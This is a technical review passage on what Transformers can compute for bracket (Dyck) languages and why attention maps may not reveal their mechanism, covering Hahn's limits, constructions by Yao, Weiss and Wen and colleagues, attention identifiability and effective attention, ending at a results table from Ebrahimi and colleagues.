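Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that a Transformer with hard attention cannot recognise a Dyck language, even one with a single type of bracket. A hard-attention head puts all its weight on the position with the highest score. The theorem holds for any fixed number of layers and heads as the strings grow without limit, regardless of the feed-forward networks or the size of the weights.

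In the proof, Hahn fixes a small share of the input symbols, chosen to attract the highest attention scores. Each head in the first layer can then depend on only a few of the symbols that remain free. He repeats this step for every layer, until the model's answer depends on at most $c$ free symbols, where $c$ does not grow with the length of the string. For brackets, he also makes the first fifth of the string all opening brackets and the last fifth all closing brackets. The symbols in between can still make the string balanced or unbalanced, but nearly all of them have no effect on the model's answer, so it must get some strings wrong.

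His result for ordinary softmax attention is weaker. In a string of length $n$, changing one symbol before the last changes the model's final vector by only $O(1/n)$. Suppose a long prefix contains one unclosed round bracket. Replacing it with a square bracket changes which closing bracket may follow but barely changes the final vector, so the model has to guess between the two types. Its loss is then about $\ln 2$, or 0.69, while a perfect predictor's loss would be zero.

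This argument assumes that small changes in a layer's input cause only small changes in its output. It limits the model's loss but not its accuracy, because a model that gives the right bracket a probability just above one half still ranks it first. Hahn explains that an equally strong limit on accuracy would settle a long-standing open problem in complexity theory.

Both results concern strings of unlimited length. Hahn notes that for any maximum length, some Transformer handles every shorter string perfectly, although it may need more layers, more heads or larger weights as that maximum grows. The theorems therefore don't predict failure on the short strings used in most experiments. They also don't cover bounded nesting. The hard-attention proof relies on strings that start with $n/5$ opening brackets, and a depth limit of $D$ excludes such strings once $n$ is greater than $5D$.

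### Cancelling pairs from the inside out

Yao and colleagues used the depth limit $D$ to build two Transformers for bounded brackets. One checks complete strings with $D+1$ layers of hard attention. Each position stores its bracket, its place in the string as $i/n$, a bit $m_i$ that becomes 1 when the bracket is matched, and an error bit.

Each of the first $D$ layers has three heads. One copies the position's own vector. Another attends to the nearest unmatched bracket on the left, which it finds with the rule

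$$j^* = \arg\max_{j<i}\left(\frac{j}{n} - m_j\right).$$

Matched brackets have one point subtracted from their score, which is more than any difference in position can offset, so an unmatched bracket always has the highest score if there is one. The third head does the same on the right.

The feed-forward network then compares each unmatched opening bracket with the bracket found on its right, and each unmatched closing bracket with the one found on its left. If one is an opening bracket and the other a closing bracket of the same type, both count as matched from then on. If their types differ, the network records an error. If both are opening or both are closing, nothing changes. The last layer accepts the string if no bracket has an error or remains unmatched.

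In `(()[])`, the first layer matches position 2 with 3 and position 4 with 5. Positions 1 and 6 stay unmatched because position 1 is next to another opening bracket and position 6 is next to another closing one. The second layer matches them with each other, since they are the only brackets left, and the third layer accepts the string. For `([)]`, the first layer already records an error, because the square bracket at position 2 is followed by a round closing bracket.

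This model's attention maps would be easy to misread. No brackets have been matched before the first layer, so that layer's left head attends to the previous position in every row, exactly as the baseline previous-token head does. In the second layer, position 1 is the only unmatched bracket to the left of positions 2 to 6, so all five rows put their full weight on it. This produces a dark column that looks like an attention sink, although one of its cells marks the match between positions 1 and 6.

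A causal language model could not use this design as it stands, because the right-hand head reads later tokens.

### Counting depth and then matching it

The other construction has only two layers, works with a causal mask and predicts the next bracket. In the first layer, one head spreads its attention evenly over all the positions up to the current one. Opening brackets have a value of $+1$ and closing brackets $-1$, so the head's output is the current depth $d_i$ divided by the position:

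$$\frac{1}{i}\sum_{j \le i} v_j = \frac{d_i}{i}.$$

This number does not identify the depth, since a depth of 1 at position 5 and a depth of 2 at position 10 both give 0.2. The feed-forward network therefore forms the pair $\left(\frac{D+2-d_i}{i}, \frac{d_i}{i}\right)$, and LayerNorm rescales it, which removes the common factor $1/i$. Each depth ends up as its own point on a circle:

$$\mathbf{d}_i = (\cos\theta(d_i),\ \sin\theta(d_i)), \qquad \theta(d) = \arctan\frac{d}{D+2-d}.$$

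The dot product of two such points is 1 if the depths are equal and less than $1 - \frac{1}{10D^2}$ if they differ.

In the second layer, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = 20D^2\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j + \frac{j}{n} + 2o_j,$$

where $o_j$ is 1 for an opening bracket or the start token and 0 for a closing bracket. The first term favours positions at the same depth, the last favours opening brackets, and the middle term breaks ties in favour of the later position. The highest score therefore goes to

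$$j^* = \max\{\,j \le i : d_j = d_i \text{ and } o_j = 1\,\},$$

the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. This is always the last unclosed bracket. Another bracket could open at the same depth later only if the depth had dropped in between, and the earlier bracket would then have closed.

An example is the attention row at position 5, where the model has to predict the final closing bracket after the prefix `(()[]`. The full string has six brackets, and the maximum depth is 2.

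| Position $j$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | `(` | `(` | `)` | `[` | `]` |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Score $s_{5j}$ | 82.17 | 73.89 | 80.50 | 74.22 | 80.83 |
| Weight with hard attention | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight with ordinary softmax | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

The table leaves out the start token, which scores lower than position 1. Yao and colleagues use hard attention in this layer, so all the weight goes to the unclosed bracket. With an ordinary softmax, the same scores would put almost a third of the weight on two closing brackets at the same depth. Multiplying every score by 10 would raise the weight on position 1 above 0.999.

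From this position, the feed-forward network determines which type of bracket can close next. It also allows any opening bracket if the depth is below $D$.

The other rows of the map are less distinctive. At positions 2 and 4, the last unclosed bracket is the current one, so the head attends to its own position. At position 6 nothing is left to close, and the head attends to the start token, which stands for an empty stack. A large weight on the start token is correct there, and a score that excludes the token would miss it. In the first layer's map, each row $i$ has a weight of $1/i$ in every visible cell, whatever the brackets are, so the map does not show the nesting even though this layer does the counting.

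Yao and colleagues argue that the construction explains the stack-like pattern that Ebrahimi and colleagues observed in trained models. They also extend the construction to unbounded nesting, provided the model receives the length $n$ as an input. This is consistent with Hahn's theorem for softmax attention, which assumes that no layer magnifies a small difference by a factor that grows with $n$, because LayerNorm can do so. The numbers inside the model still need more digits as strings get longer, and Yao and colleagues warn that a model may not learn the unbounded version effectively.

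### Writing attention patterns as programs

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a programming language whose basic operations correspond to parts of a Transformer. `select` compares every pair of positions and produces a table of true and false entries. `aggregate` then averages the values at the positions marked true in each row. Each `select` table is a predicted attention matrix, with equal weights on the chosen positions in each row.

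For example, `select(indices, indices, <=)` marks the current position and all earlier ones. Averaging over them gives the fraction of opening brackets so far, and subtracting the fraction of closing brackets gives $d_i/i$, the same quantity as in the first layer of the two-layer construction. Weiss and colleagues use this calculation in a program for Shuffle-Dyck with two bracket types. The program checks that neither balance ever becomes negative and that both end at zero. It needs two layers and three heads in total.

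They also wrote a program for the ordinary Dyck language. It labels each prefix as balanced, unfinished or illegal, and uses the same number of layers and heads for any number of bracket types. Hahn's theorem for hard attention does not rule this out, because a RASP head can average over many positions and the calculations at each position are almost unrestricted. A RASP program does not specify how wide the vectors of a real model would have to be.

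Weiss and colleagues then trained Transformers of the sizes their programs required and compared the learned attention with the predicted patterns. The best bracket models reached 99.67% accuracy with one bracket type and 99.85% with two, but neither learned the predicted attention. A model that counted how often each token occurred matched its predicted pattern most clearly. In a model that reversed strings, the second layer matched the program exactly, but the first layer attended more to the last position, although the program specified uniform attention.

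In a separate experiment, they supervised the attention directly by penalizing the squared difference between the model's attention matrices and the program's. They trained models on three tasks: sorting tokens, ordering them by frequency, and counting how many distinct tokens share each token's frequency. All three models exceeded 99% accuracy and learned patterns similar to the intended ones. This shows that a trained Transformer can implement the programs, but it is little evidence of what a model learns without the penalty, and none of the tasks involved brackets.

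RASP also provides test cases for interpretability methods, because a compiler can turn a RASP program into a Transformer whose mechanism is known in advance. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that these compiled models use only hard attention and often have more layers than they need. A method that interprets them correctly may therefore still fail on trained models, which usually have softer attention.

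### Parsing with attention that depends only on position

Richer grammars require a model to combine phrases of many kinds and lengths. In *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) built a Transformer that runs the Inside–Outside algorithm, which uses dynamic programming on grammars whose rules have probabilities. Each rule in their grammars replaces a nonterminal with either two nonterminals or a single word.

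The inside probability $\alpha(A,i,j)$ is the probability that the nonterminal $A$ generates exactly the words from $i$ to $j$. The algorithm computes it from shorter phrases:

$$\alpha(A,i,j) = \sum_{i \le t < j}\ \sum_{A \to XY} P(A \to XY)\cdot \alpha(X,i,t)\cdot \alpha(Y,t+1,j).$$

Here $A$ splits into $X$, which covers the words up to $t$, and $Y$, which covers the rest of the phrase. The sum runs over every rule and every split point. A second pass computes outside probabilities, which cover the words outside the phrase. Multiplying the inside and outside probabilities gives each possible phrase a score, and the algorithm builds the tree from these scores.

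In the Transformer, layer $\ell$ computes the inside probabilities of all phrases of $\ell+1$ words. By then, position $i$ holds the probabilities of the shorter phrases that start there, and position $i+\ell$ holds those of the shorter phrases that end there. A head for the nonterminal $A$ multiplies the two lists together, weighted by the rule probabilities, to produce the sum above, so its attention score is the inside probability. About the same number of additional layers compute the outside probabilities.

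Each of these heads attends only to the position a fixed distance away, which depends on the layer and never on the sentence. The grammatical information is in the size of the attention score. Zhao and colleagues use ReLU attention, which preserves that size, whereas rescaling each row to sum to 1 would turn every nonzero score into 1. On the metrics used to evaluate attention maps, these heads would do no better than a purely positional baseline, although the model computes the probability of every possible phrase.

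For an English grammar with 1,600 nonterminals and sentences of 25 words, the exact construction needs about 50 layers with 1,600 heads each, and vectors with 80,000 entries. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and vectors with 768 entries. Zhao and colleagues reduced the number of heads to 15 by keeping only the most frequent nonterminals and compressing their probabilities. This lowered the trees' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 75.9% to 68.2%. A rule that always branches to the right scores below 40%. The reduced model has close to the same number of heads as BERT, but it still needs about four times as many layers.

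Zhao and colleagues also proved that the algorithm achieves the lowest possible loss at filling in hidden words if the text comes from such a grammar. Training should therefore favour the same probabilities, but any other method that made the same predictions would have an equally low loss. They then trained BERT-style models on artificial text from a grammar fitted to English, so that the models could not infer the structure from word meanings. Simple probes recovered approximate trees from the models' vectors, which also contained information about the phrase probabilities that the algorithm computes. Zhao and colleagues conclude that this kind of training is biased towards the algorithm. The probes are evidence that the models encode this information, but they do not show whether the attention heads work as in the construction.

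Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) construct a Transformer for grammars without recursion in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*. In these grammars, every path from the root of the tree to a word has the same length. Each attention weight depends only on the two positions it connects, so the attention map is identical for every string of the same length. The model still builds the tree from the bottom up and predicts which words can come next. Its number of layers grows in proportion to the depth of the grammar, and its number of neurons grows in proportion to the number of possible tree shapes and with the square of the number of rules.

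A grammar of this kind generates only finitely many sentences, so a large enough Transformer could memorise them. That would take exponentially many neurons, and the construction needs far fewer. Nandakumar and colleagues describe the attention heads in their construction as mirroring the tree-building attention that Allen-Zhu and Li reported in trained models. The resemblance can only be partial, because the constructed heads ignore the words and so cannot adjust to where the phrases of a particular sentence end.

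### Sufficient patterns and necessary ones

Each construction proves that some choice of weights produces a certain attention pattern and solves the task, but not that training finds those weights. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) explores that question with RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP adapted to causal models, on the idea that short programs are easy for Transformers to represent. According to *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024), Transformers tend to handle inputs of new lengths on tasks with short programs. But the paper also suggests that a short program does not make a task easy to learn, because a large model with random starting weights mixes many computations.

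Yao and colleagues trained two-layer models on 16 bounded bracket languages, with up to 128 bracket types and a depth of up to 15. Accuracy was above 99.9% at the training lengths and above 94% on longer strings. With so few layers and a causal mask, these models could not have cancelled pairs from the inside out, as the deeper construction does. Their accuracy is consistent with the two-layer construction, but equally with any other two-layer solution.

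Different attention patterns can solve the same task. The two constructions of Yao and colleagues can both be adapted to check bounded bracket strings, but their attention maps look nothing alike. Weiss and colleagues found a similar case in trained models. Their sorting program needs two layers, but models with only one layer still averaged 99.0% accuracy. These models had nearly uniform attention and had apparently learned to count each token and work out the sorted order from the totals. For brackets, Wen and colleagues proved that even two-layer models that solve the task perfectly can have a wide range of attention patterns.

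## Proofs that different attention patterns can compute the same thing

An attention head outputs a weighted average, and different weights can produce the same average. Suppose three positions have values of 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both produce an output of 2. The first map suggests that the head ignores the middle position and the second that it uses only that position, but the rest of the model receives the same number. Any weights of the form $(t,\ 1-2t,\ t)$ with $t$ between 0 and 0.5 give the same output.

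The same ambiguity affects heads whose values are long vectors, and it extends to whole models.

### Strings longer than the head's dimension

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that the ambiguity is unavoidable once a string is long enough. Let $a_1, \dots, a_n$ be one row of attention weights, and let $t_j = W_O v_j$ be the vector that position $j$ supplies. Adding $\tilde a_j$ to each weight leaves the head's output the same, and keeps the sum of the weights at 1, if

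$$\sum_j \tilde a_j\, t_j = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j \tilde a_j = 0.$$

When the value vectors have $d_v$ entries, these conditions give at most $d_v + 1$ independent equations in $n$ unknowns, so at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent changes satisfy them. The example above has three positions and one-entry values, which leaves a single direction of change, $(1, -2, 1)$. The new weights must also be positive, and a small enough step keeps them positive because softmax weights are always above zero.

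Each head in BERT has value vectors with 64 entries, so for every passage of 66 tokens or more, different attention weights exist that give the same output from the head. Later layers then receive the same vectors, and the model's final output does not change.

When a head concentrates its attention, the alternative weights can be very close to the original ones. If the weights in the example are (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the alternatives range only from (0.97, 0.03, 0) to (0.985, 0, 0.015). A row with all its weight on the first position has no alternative, because no other weights give an average of 1. The row (0, 1, 0) has alternatives, because 2 lies between the other two values. Whether a sharply stack-like row has alternatives therefore depends on the value vectors.

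Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, objected that alternative weights count only if the head could produce them. Brunner and colleagues had checked that the new weights gave the same output, but not that any queries and keys could generate them. The scores for a string form an $n \times n$ matrix whose rank is at most $d_k$, the number of entries in a key, and this can limit which weights are possible. For example, if two positions have identical input vectors, moving weight from one to the other would not affect the output, but the head cannot do this because identical vectors have identical keys and therefore always receive equal weights.

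Bhardwaj and colleagues concluded that attention weights are not unique, but are closer to unique than the original proof suggested. They also designed Transformers whose weights are closer to unique, by shortening the key vectors or lengthening the value vectors, and found no loss of performance on ten text-classification datasets.

These arguments apply to one string at a time. A model's query and key matrices determine its attention on every string at once, so an alternative attention pattern for one string does not show that two models with different maps could both master a language. Counting equations also does not guarantee an alternative for very small models. The bracket models that Wen and colleagues trained had vectors with 50 entries, and their training strings had fewer than 28 brackets.

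### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed a remedy, which is to remove the part of each row that cannot affect the output. They split the row into two parts at right angles to each other:

$$a = a^{\parallel} + a^{\perp}, \qquad \sum_j a^{\parallel}_j\, t_j = 0.$$

The remainder, $a^{\perp}$, is the effective attention. In the example, (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) have the same effective attention, $(\tfrac17, \tfrac27, \tfrac37)$, which also gives an output of 2. This removes the ambiguity, but the result resembles neither original row. Its weights sum to only 0.86, and the largest is on the third position, where (0, 1, 0) has zero weight.

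*Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (Sun and Marasović, 2021) explains how to compute effective attention with a singular value decomposition of the value matrix, and compares it with ordinary attention in BERT on five language tasks. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, a classifier labelled 27.9% of the ordinary maps and 11.5% of the effective ones as vertical stripes, which mostly come from attention to special tokens. It labelled 4.5% of the ordinary maps and 32.6% of the effective ones as block patterns, in which words attend within their own sentence. The classifier was trained on ordinary maps, so its labels for the effective ones are less certain.

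In all but one task, the separator token no longer dominated, and weight shifted towards words. The special token at the start of each passage kept its weight, although Brunner and colleagues had expected that weight to fade too. Sun and Marasović recommend using effective attention to study how Transformers work because it is the part of attention that affects the output.

Effective attention has practical limits. Its weights can be negative or greater than 1, so scores that treat a row as shares of a whole no longer apply. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection, "efficient" attention, whose rows are again probability distributions. Effective attention is also slow to compute, because every head needs its own decomposition for every input. On short strings with linearly independent value vectors, it is identical to raw attention. In BERT, Brunner and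 colleagues found that the two were identical below 64 tokens and diverged as passages got longer.

### The balance condition

Wen and colleagues asked which attention patterns let a model predict brackets perfectly at any length. They considered two-layer Transformers with one head per layer, because Yao and colleagues had shown by construction that two layers are enough.

They also assumed a minimal first layer, whose output at each position depends only on the bracket's type, its depth and whether it opens or closes. With two types and a maximum depth of 4, the second layer can then receive only 16 different bracket vectors, plus one for the start token, and has no information about where in the string a bracket is. They chose this assumption to leave few possible models. If these have many solutions, a less restricted set of models has at least as many.

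Let $e(x)$ be the first layer's output for a bracket $x$. Take an opening bracket $o$ and its matching closing bracket $c$, and let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be any two closing brackets that leave at least one bracket open. The balance condition is

$$\big(e(o) - e(c)\big)^{\top} W_K^{\top} W_Q \big(e(q_1) - e(q_2)\big) = 0,$$

where $W_K$ and $W_Q$ are the second layer's key and query matrices. If $s(q,x)$ is the attention score that position $q$ gives to bracket $x$, the same condition reads

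$$s(q_1,o) - s(q_1,c) = s(q_2,o) - s(q_2,c).$$

The scores can be anything, as long as the difference between an opening bracket's score and its match's score is the same from every such position. For example, one closing bracket might give a pair scores of 2 and 1, and another might give the same pair 7 and 6.

The contributions of a matched pair of brackets can cancel if the gap between their scores is constant. Before normalisation, a bracket with score $s$ contributes $e^s$ times its value vector. If the opening bracket has value vector $v$ and scores 1 higher than the closing bracket, the two cancel when the closing bracket's value vector points the opposite way and is $e^1$, or 2.72, times as long. With scores of 2 and 1, the contributions are $7.39\,v$ and $-2.72 \times 2.72\,v$, which sum to zero. With scores of 7 and 6, both contributions are much larger but still sum to zero.

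With two bracket types and a maximum depth of 4, six kinds of closing bracket leave an earlier bracket open, and each has a score for each of 16 kinds of bracket. The balance condition imposes 40 equations on these 96 scores, so 56 can still vary. In the slides for their paper, Wen and colleagues describe the condition as a very weak constraint on attention patterns. The condition does not constrain rows at opening brackets, where the current bracket is itself the last unclosed one, or rows where no bracket remains open.

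### Why matched pairs have to cancel

The proof that the condition is necessary resembles the pumping lemma, a standard tool for regular languages that involves repeating part of a string many times and checking whether the result still belongs to the language. Wen and colleagues start with a prefix that ends in a closing bracket and has at least one bracket still open, then insert a matched pair $\beta$ times. The insertions don't affect which bracket should close next, so a perfect model's prediction must stay the same.

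With a minimal first layer, each inserted pair adds the same vector $w$ to the head's unnormalised output. If the original prefix contributes $z$, the total is $z + \beta w$. LayerNorm rescales this total to length 1, which also removes the softmax denominator. If $w$ is not zero, then

$$\frac{z + \beta w}{\|z + \beta w\|} \longrightarrow \frac{w}{\|w\|} \qquad \text{as } \beta \to \infty.$$

The limit doesn't contain $z$, which was the only part that depended on the unclosed bracket. Suppose that $z$ is $(1, 0)$ when the unclosed bracket is round and $(0, 1)$ when it is square, and that each extra pair adds $w = (0.1, 0.1)$. With no extra pairs, the two outputs are 1.41 apart. After 1,000 pairs, they are $(0.711, 0.704)$ and $(0.704, 0.711)$, only 0.01 apart. A continuous feed-forward network must eventually make nearly the same prediction for both, although the correct predictions differ.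 A model that is perfect at every length must therefore have $w = 0$:

$$e^{s(q,o)}\, v_o + e^{s(q,c)}\, v_c = 0.$$

Comparing the lengths of the two terms gives

$$s(q,o) - s(q,c) = \ln\frac{\|v_c\|}{\|v_o\|}.$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $q$, so the gap between the scores must be the same for every $q$, which is the balance condition. This step requires that no bracket's value vector is zero after LayerNorm subtracts the mean. Two zero vectors would cancel whatever their scores, so the equation would not limit the attention weights.

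### A construction in which attention can vary

To prove that the condition is also sufficient, Wen and colleagues choose the value vectors and the feed-forward network. They give each opening bracket of a given type and depth a value vector with its own direction. The matching closing bracket's vector points the opposite way, with its length set by the gap in their scores. Matched pairs then cancel in the head's output, leaving a weighted sum of the vectors for the unclosed brackets.

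The feed-forward network has six layers. The first two identify the current bracket, which arrives through the residual connection, and find the type of the unclosed bracket at each depth. The next two select the entry at the current depth, which is the top of the stack. The last two turn that information into probabilities for the next token. The attention head therefore only has to deliver the contents of the stack.

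The theorem guarantees that if the attention scores are balanced and the first layer's vectors are linearly independent, some choice of the other weights solves the task. A particular model can meet the condition and still predict badly, for example if it has suitable query and key matrices but the wrong value vectors.

In the extreme case, the query and key matrices are zero, so every score is zero, attention is uniform, and the condition holds automatically. Wen and colleagues use uniform attention in the first layer too, where it computes depth much as in the construction by Yao and colleagues. Here the start token supplies a constant 1 in a separate entry, so the average is proportional to $(\text{depth}, 1)$ before LayerNorm rescales it. Without the start token, the model could not distinguish `(` from `((`, because both have the same average.

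The prefix `([]` shows how the second layer can work with equal weights. Let $\mathbf a$ be the value vector of a round opening bracket at depth 1 and $\mathbf b$ that of a square one at depth 2. The closing square bracket has the value $-\mathbf b$, and the start token has a value of zero. Each of the four tokens gets a weight of 1/4:

$$h = \tfrac14\big(\mathbf 0 + \mathbf a + \mathbf b - \mathbf b\big) = \tfrac14\,\mathbf a.$$

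Only a multiple of the vector for the round bracket is left, so the next closing bracket must be round. A stack-like row, with all its weight on the round bracket, leads to the same prediction:

| | Start | `(` | `[` | `]` | Head's output | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value vector | $\mathbf 0$ | $\mathbf a$ | $\mathbf b$ | $-\mathbf b$ | | |
| Uniform weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | $0.25\,\mathbf a$ | $\mathbf a$ |
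| Stack-like weights | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $\mathbf a$ | $\mathbf a$ |
| Weights mostly on the closed pair | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.48 | $0.02\,\mathbf a$ | $\mathbf a$ |

In the table, $\mathbf a$ has length 1 and its entries average zero, so LayerNorm only rescales the output. A heat map of the last row would be misleading, because 96% of the attention weight is on the two brackets that have no bearing on the prediction, yet the model still gets the right answer.

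After the deeper prefix `([()`, uniform attention gives $(\mathbf a + \mathbf b)/5$, which contains both unclosed brackets. The feed-forward network then has to select the one at the current depth of 2, which is the square bracket. A stack-like head makes this selection in the attention layer and outputs $\mathbf b$ alone.

### Structure in the weights and values together

Wen and colleagues argue that attention patterns like the uniform one are not faithful explanations, meaning that they do not match the computation that produced the output. This is right about the weights, but the uniform-attention model still represents the grammar. Its value vectors pair each opening bracket with its match, and the head's output contains exactly the brackets that are still open. The balance condition is a kind of grammatical structure, and any model that meets the theorem's assumptions and predicts perfectly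 must satisfy it.

Some measures that include value vectors can reveal this structure. For the uniform row after `([]`, the effective attention is $(0, \tfrac14, 0, 0)$, which is the stack-like row divided by 4. The contribution weights of Cunningham and Muça Cirone are 1 for the round bracket and 0 for everything else. The weighted lengths of Kobayashi and colleagues don't reveal it, because they ignore direction and give all three brackets a score of $\tfrac14$.

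Effective attention and contribution weights are harder to interpret when a string repeats itself. After `()([]`, the last unclosed bracket is at position 3, but the round bracket at position 1 has the same type and depth and therefore the same value vector. The effective attention on the first three brackets is $\tfrac1{18}$, $-\tfrac1{18}$ and $\tfrac1{18}$, and their contribution weights are 1, −1 and 1. Both measures show that one round bracket is unclosed, but not whether it is the one at position 1 or position 3.

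### Nearly perfect models

Training never reaches a perfect model, so Wen and colleagues also proved an approximate version of the theorem. Let $u_o$ and $u_c$ be the unnormalised contributions of an opening bracket and its match. If the model's loss on strings of length $N$ is small enough, then

$$\|u_o + u_c\| \le \frac{C}{N}\,P.$$

Here $P$ measures the head's unnormalised output on a short prefix with few matched brackets, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the maximum depth, the loss and how sharply the feed-forward network can respond to small changes. The factor $1/N$ appears because a long string can contain about $N/2$ matched pairs, each of which may leave a small remainder, and the total must not hide the contribution of the unclosed brackets. A corollary extends the result to training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, if the penalty is weak enough.

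The loss has to be extraordinarily small, however. Its upper limit is

$$\left(\frac{q(1-q)}{k^2}\right)^{N}\varepsilon,$$

where $k$ is the number of bracket types, $q$ is the probability of an opening bracket when both kinds are possible, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. This limit ensures that the model predicts well even after the rarest prefix. The theorem also requires $N$ to be more than eight times the maximum depth. With two types, a maximum depth of 4 and $q = 0.5$, the shortest length it covers is 33, and the loss would have to be below about $1.8 \times 10^{-40}\,\varepsilon$. No training run could verify such a loss, and the strings in the main experiments were shorter than 28 brackets. The approximate theorem therefore gives a reason to expect matched pairs to roughly cancel in good models, but it doesn't guarantee this for the models that Wen and colleagues trained.

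### No single weight matrix identifies the model

A third theorem is about inspecting weight matrices instead of attention maps. It builds on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large random network already contains small networks that perform well. Given any Transformer with $L$ layers and a larger one with $4L$ layers and random weights, setting some of the larger model's weights to zero will, with high probability, make it behave almost exactly like the smaller one. The larger model's vectors need to be longer than the smaller model's only by a logarithmic factor.

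The proof uses two random layers to imitate each layer of the target model. The other $2L$ layers pass their input along unchanged. These idle layers can be anywhere in the network, so Wen and colleagues can choose any one weight matrix and place it in an idle layer. Two models that compute different functions can then contain identical versions of that matrix, so a researcher who saw only the matrix could not tell which model it came from.

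The proof shows that a single matrix need not contain any information about the task. It is weaker evidence about trained models, because it removes weights from random networks and relies on layers that do nothing. It also doesn't apply to methods that examine several matrices together.

Wen and colleagues point out that if a model's final output matrix is zero, its output is the same whatever its heads attend to. They also trained Transformers to copy bracket strings, and some heads learned to attend only to closing brackets. That pattern is easy to describe but doesn't help with copying, which a model can do by passing each token along the residual connection.

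### How far the theorems reach

The sufficiency proof depends on where LayerNorm is applied. Wen and colleagues apply it to the attention output before adding the residual vector. In the GPT design they describe as standard, the model adds the two first and then normalises the sum. A similar balance condition is still necessary in that design, but it is not sufficient for strings of unlimited length.

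In the uniform-attention example, if 100 more matched pairs follow `([]`, the head averages over 204 tokens and its output shrinks from $\mathbf a/4$ to $\mathbf a/204$. Normalising the output first restores it to full length, but if the model adds it to a residual vector of ordinary size before normalising, its contribution is tiny and keeps shrinking as the string grows. The proof also sets to zero the constant that keeps LayerNorm from dividing by very small numbers. With a positive constant, the output would eventually become too small for LayerNorm to restore.

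With a minimal first layer, the second layer receives identical vectors for the round brackets at positions 1 and 3 of `()([]`, which have the same type and depth, so it must give them equal weights. The last unclosed bracket is at position 3, so no head can produce a fully stack-like row for that prefix. Yao and colleagues avoided the problem by giving later positions slightly higher scores, which a minimal first layer rules out. A lack of perfectly stack-like maps in such models is therefore partly a result of the assumption and is weak evidence of what other models would learn, although Wen and colleagues are right that dropping the assumption can only add solutions.

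The sufficiency proof also uses a larger feed-forward network than usual. It has six layers whose width grows with $k^2D^2$, while an ordinary Transformer has two linear maps. A network this large can do much of the parsing on its own, which makes it easier for the attention to be uninformative. Wen and colleagues expect that a smaller network would work. In support, they report over 99% accuracy for models whose attention they had fixed to be uniform.

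Wen and colleagues argue that the set of solutions can only grow in larger models, because extra width can go unused and extra layers can pass their input along unchanged. Training could still favour the interpretable solutions, so they also compared the attention patterns of trained models.

### Solutions with different numbers of layers

All of these bracket models have two layers. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied tasks whose solutions can differ in depth as well. Each task involves a machine with finitely many states that updates its state $q_t$ whenever it reads a symbol $\sigma_t$:

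$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t).$$

A checker for brackets with bounded nesting depth is a finite-state machine with one state for every possible stack. A Transformer can simulate such a machine on $T$ symbols with $T$ layers, one for each update. Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a solution whose number of layers grows more slowly than $T$.

A Transformer can compute parity, or whether the number of 1s so far is odd, in at least three ways that give the same answers but would produce different attention maps. A step-by-step model passes the state from each position to the next, so its maps would show links between neighbours, and it needs a layer for every symbol. A divide-and-conquer model combines neighbouring stretches into ones twice as long at each layer, so its maps would show links over increasing distances, and it needs about seven layers for 100 symbols. A third model needs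 only one layer, in which uniform attention counts the 1s and the feed-forward network determines whether the count is odd, so its map would be flat.

Liu and colleagues proved that every finite-state machine has a shortcut whose depth grows with the logarithm of $T$. Many machines have a shortcut of constant depth, because they break down into simple counters and memory units. The exceptions contain certain complicated groups, such as the group of all permutations of five objects. For these machines, a shortcut of constant depth and reasonable width would imply that two classes of computational problems, $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{NC}^1$, are the same, which most theorists doubt.

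Liu and colleagues also checked whether training finds shortcuts. They trained models with 1 to 16 layers on 19 machines and strings of 100 symbols, and the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on every machine. In a task about moving left and right between two walls, some heads attended uniformly and others located the most recent contact with a wall, as in one of the theoretical constructions. They did not claim that the trained models implemented that construction. They describe the known types of shortcut as mutually incompatible, and managed to interpret only a few simple models.

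Solutions that agree on the training distribution can still give different answers on other strings. The parity models became less accurate on strings with unusual numbers of 1s, as expected if they were counting and had never seen those totals. On brackets, the Transformers' accuracy dropped sharply for strings longer than those in training, while an LSTM, a recurrent network that updates its state one symbol at a time, remained perfect. Testing on longer strings can therefore distinguish between algorithms that are equally accurate at the training length, even when attention maps can't.

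## Attention maps of models trained on bracket languages

The proofs show that many attention patterns can solve a bracket language, but not which ones training will produce. The first researchers to inspect trained bracket models found a head that behaved almost exactly like a stack. Later researchers, using other set-ups, mostly found other attention patterns.

### A stack-like head that still made mistakes

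Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their models to predict every bracket that could legally come next. After `[()]([`, for example, the correct set is `(`, `[` and `]`. They counted a string as correct only if the model predicted the right set at every position.

The experiment compared a Transformer whose input began with a start token with one without it, and also included LSTMs of about the same size. The table gives the percentage of strings of 102 to 126 symbols that each model got right. These strings are more than twice as long as the longest training strings, which had 50 symbols.

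| Model | One bracket type | Two types | Three types | Four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with start token | 100.0 | 58.8 | 66.9 | 72.4 |
| Transformer without start token | 98.9 | almost 0 | 5.5 | 9.1 |
| LSTM without start token | 99.6 | 73.2 | 65.1 | 60.2 |

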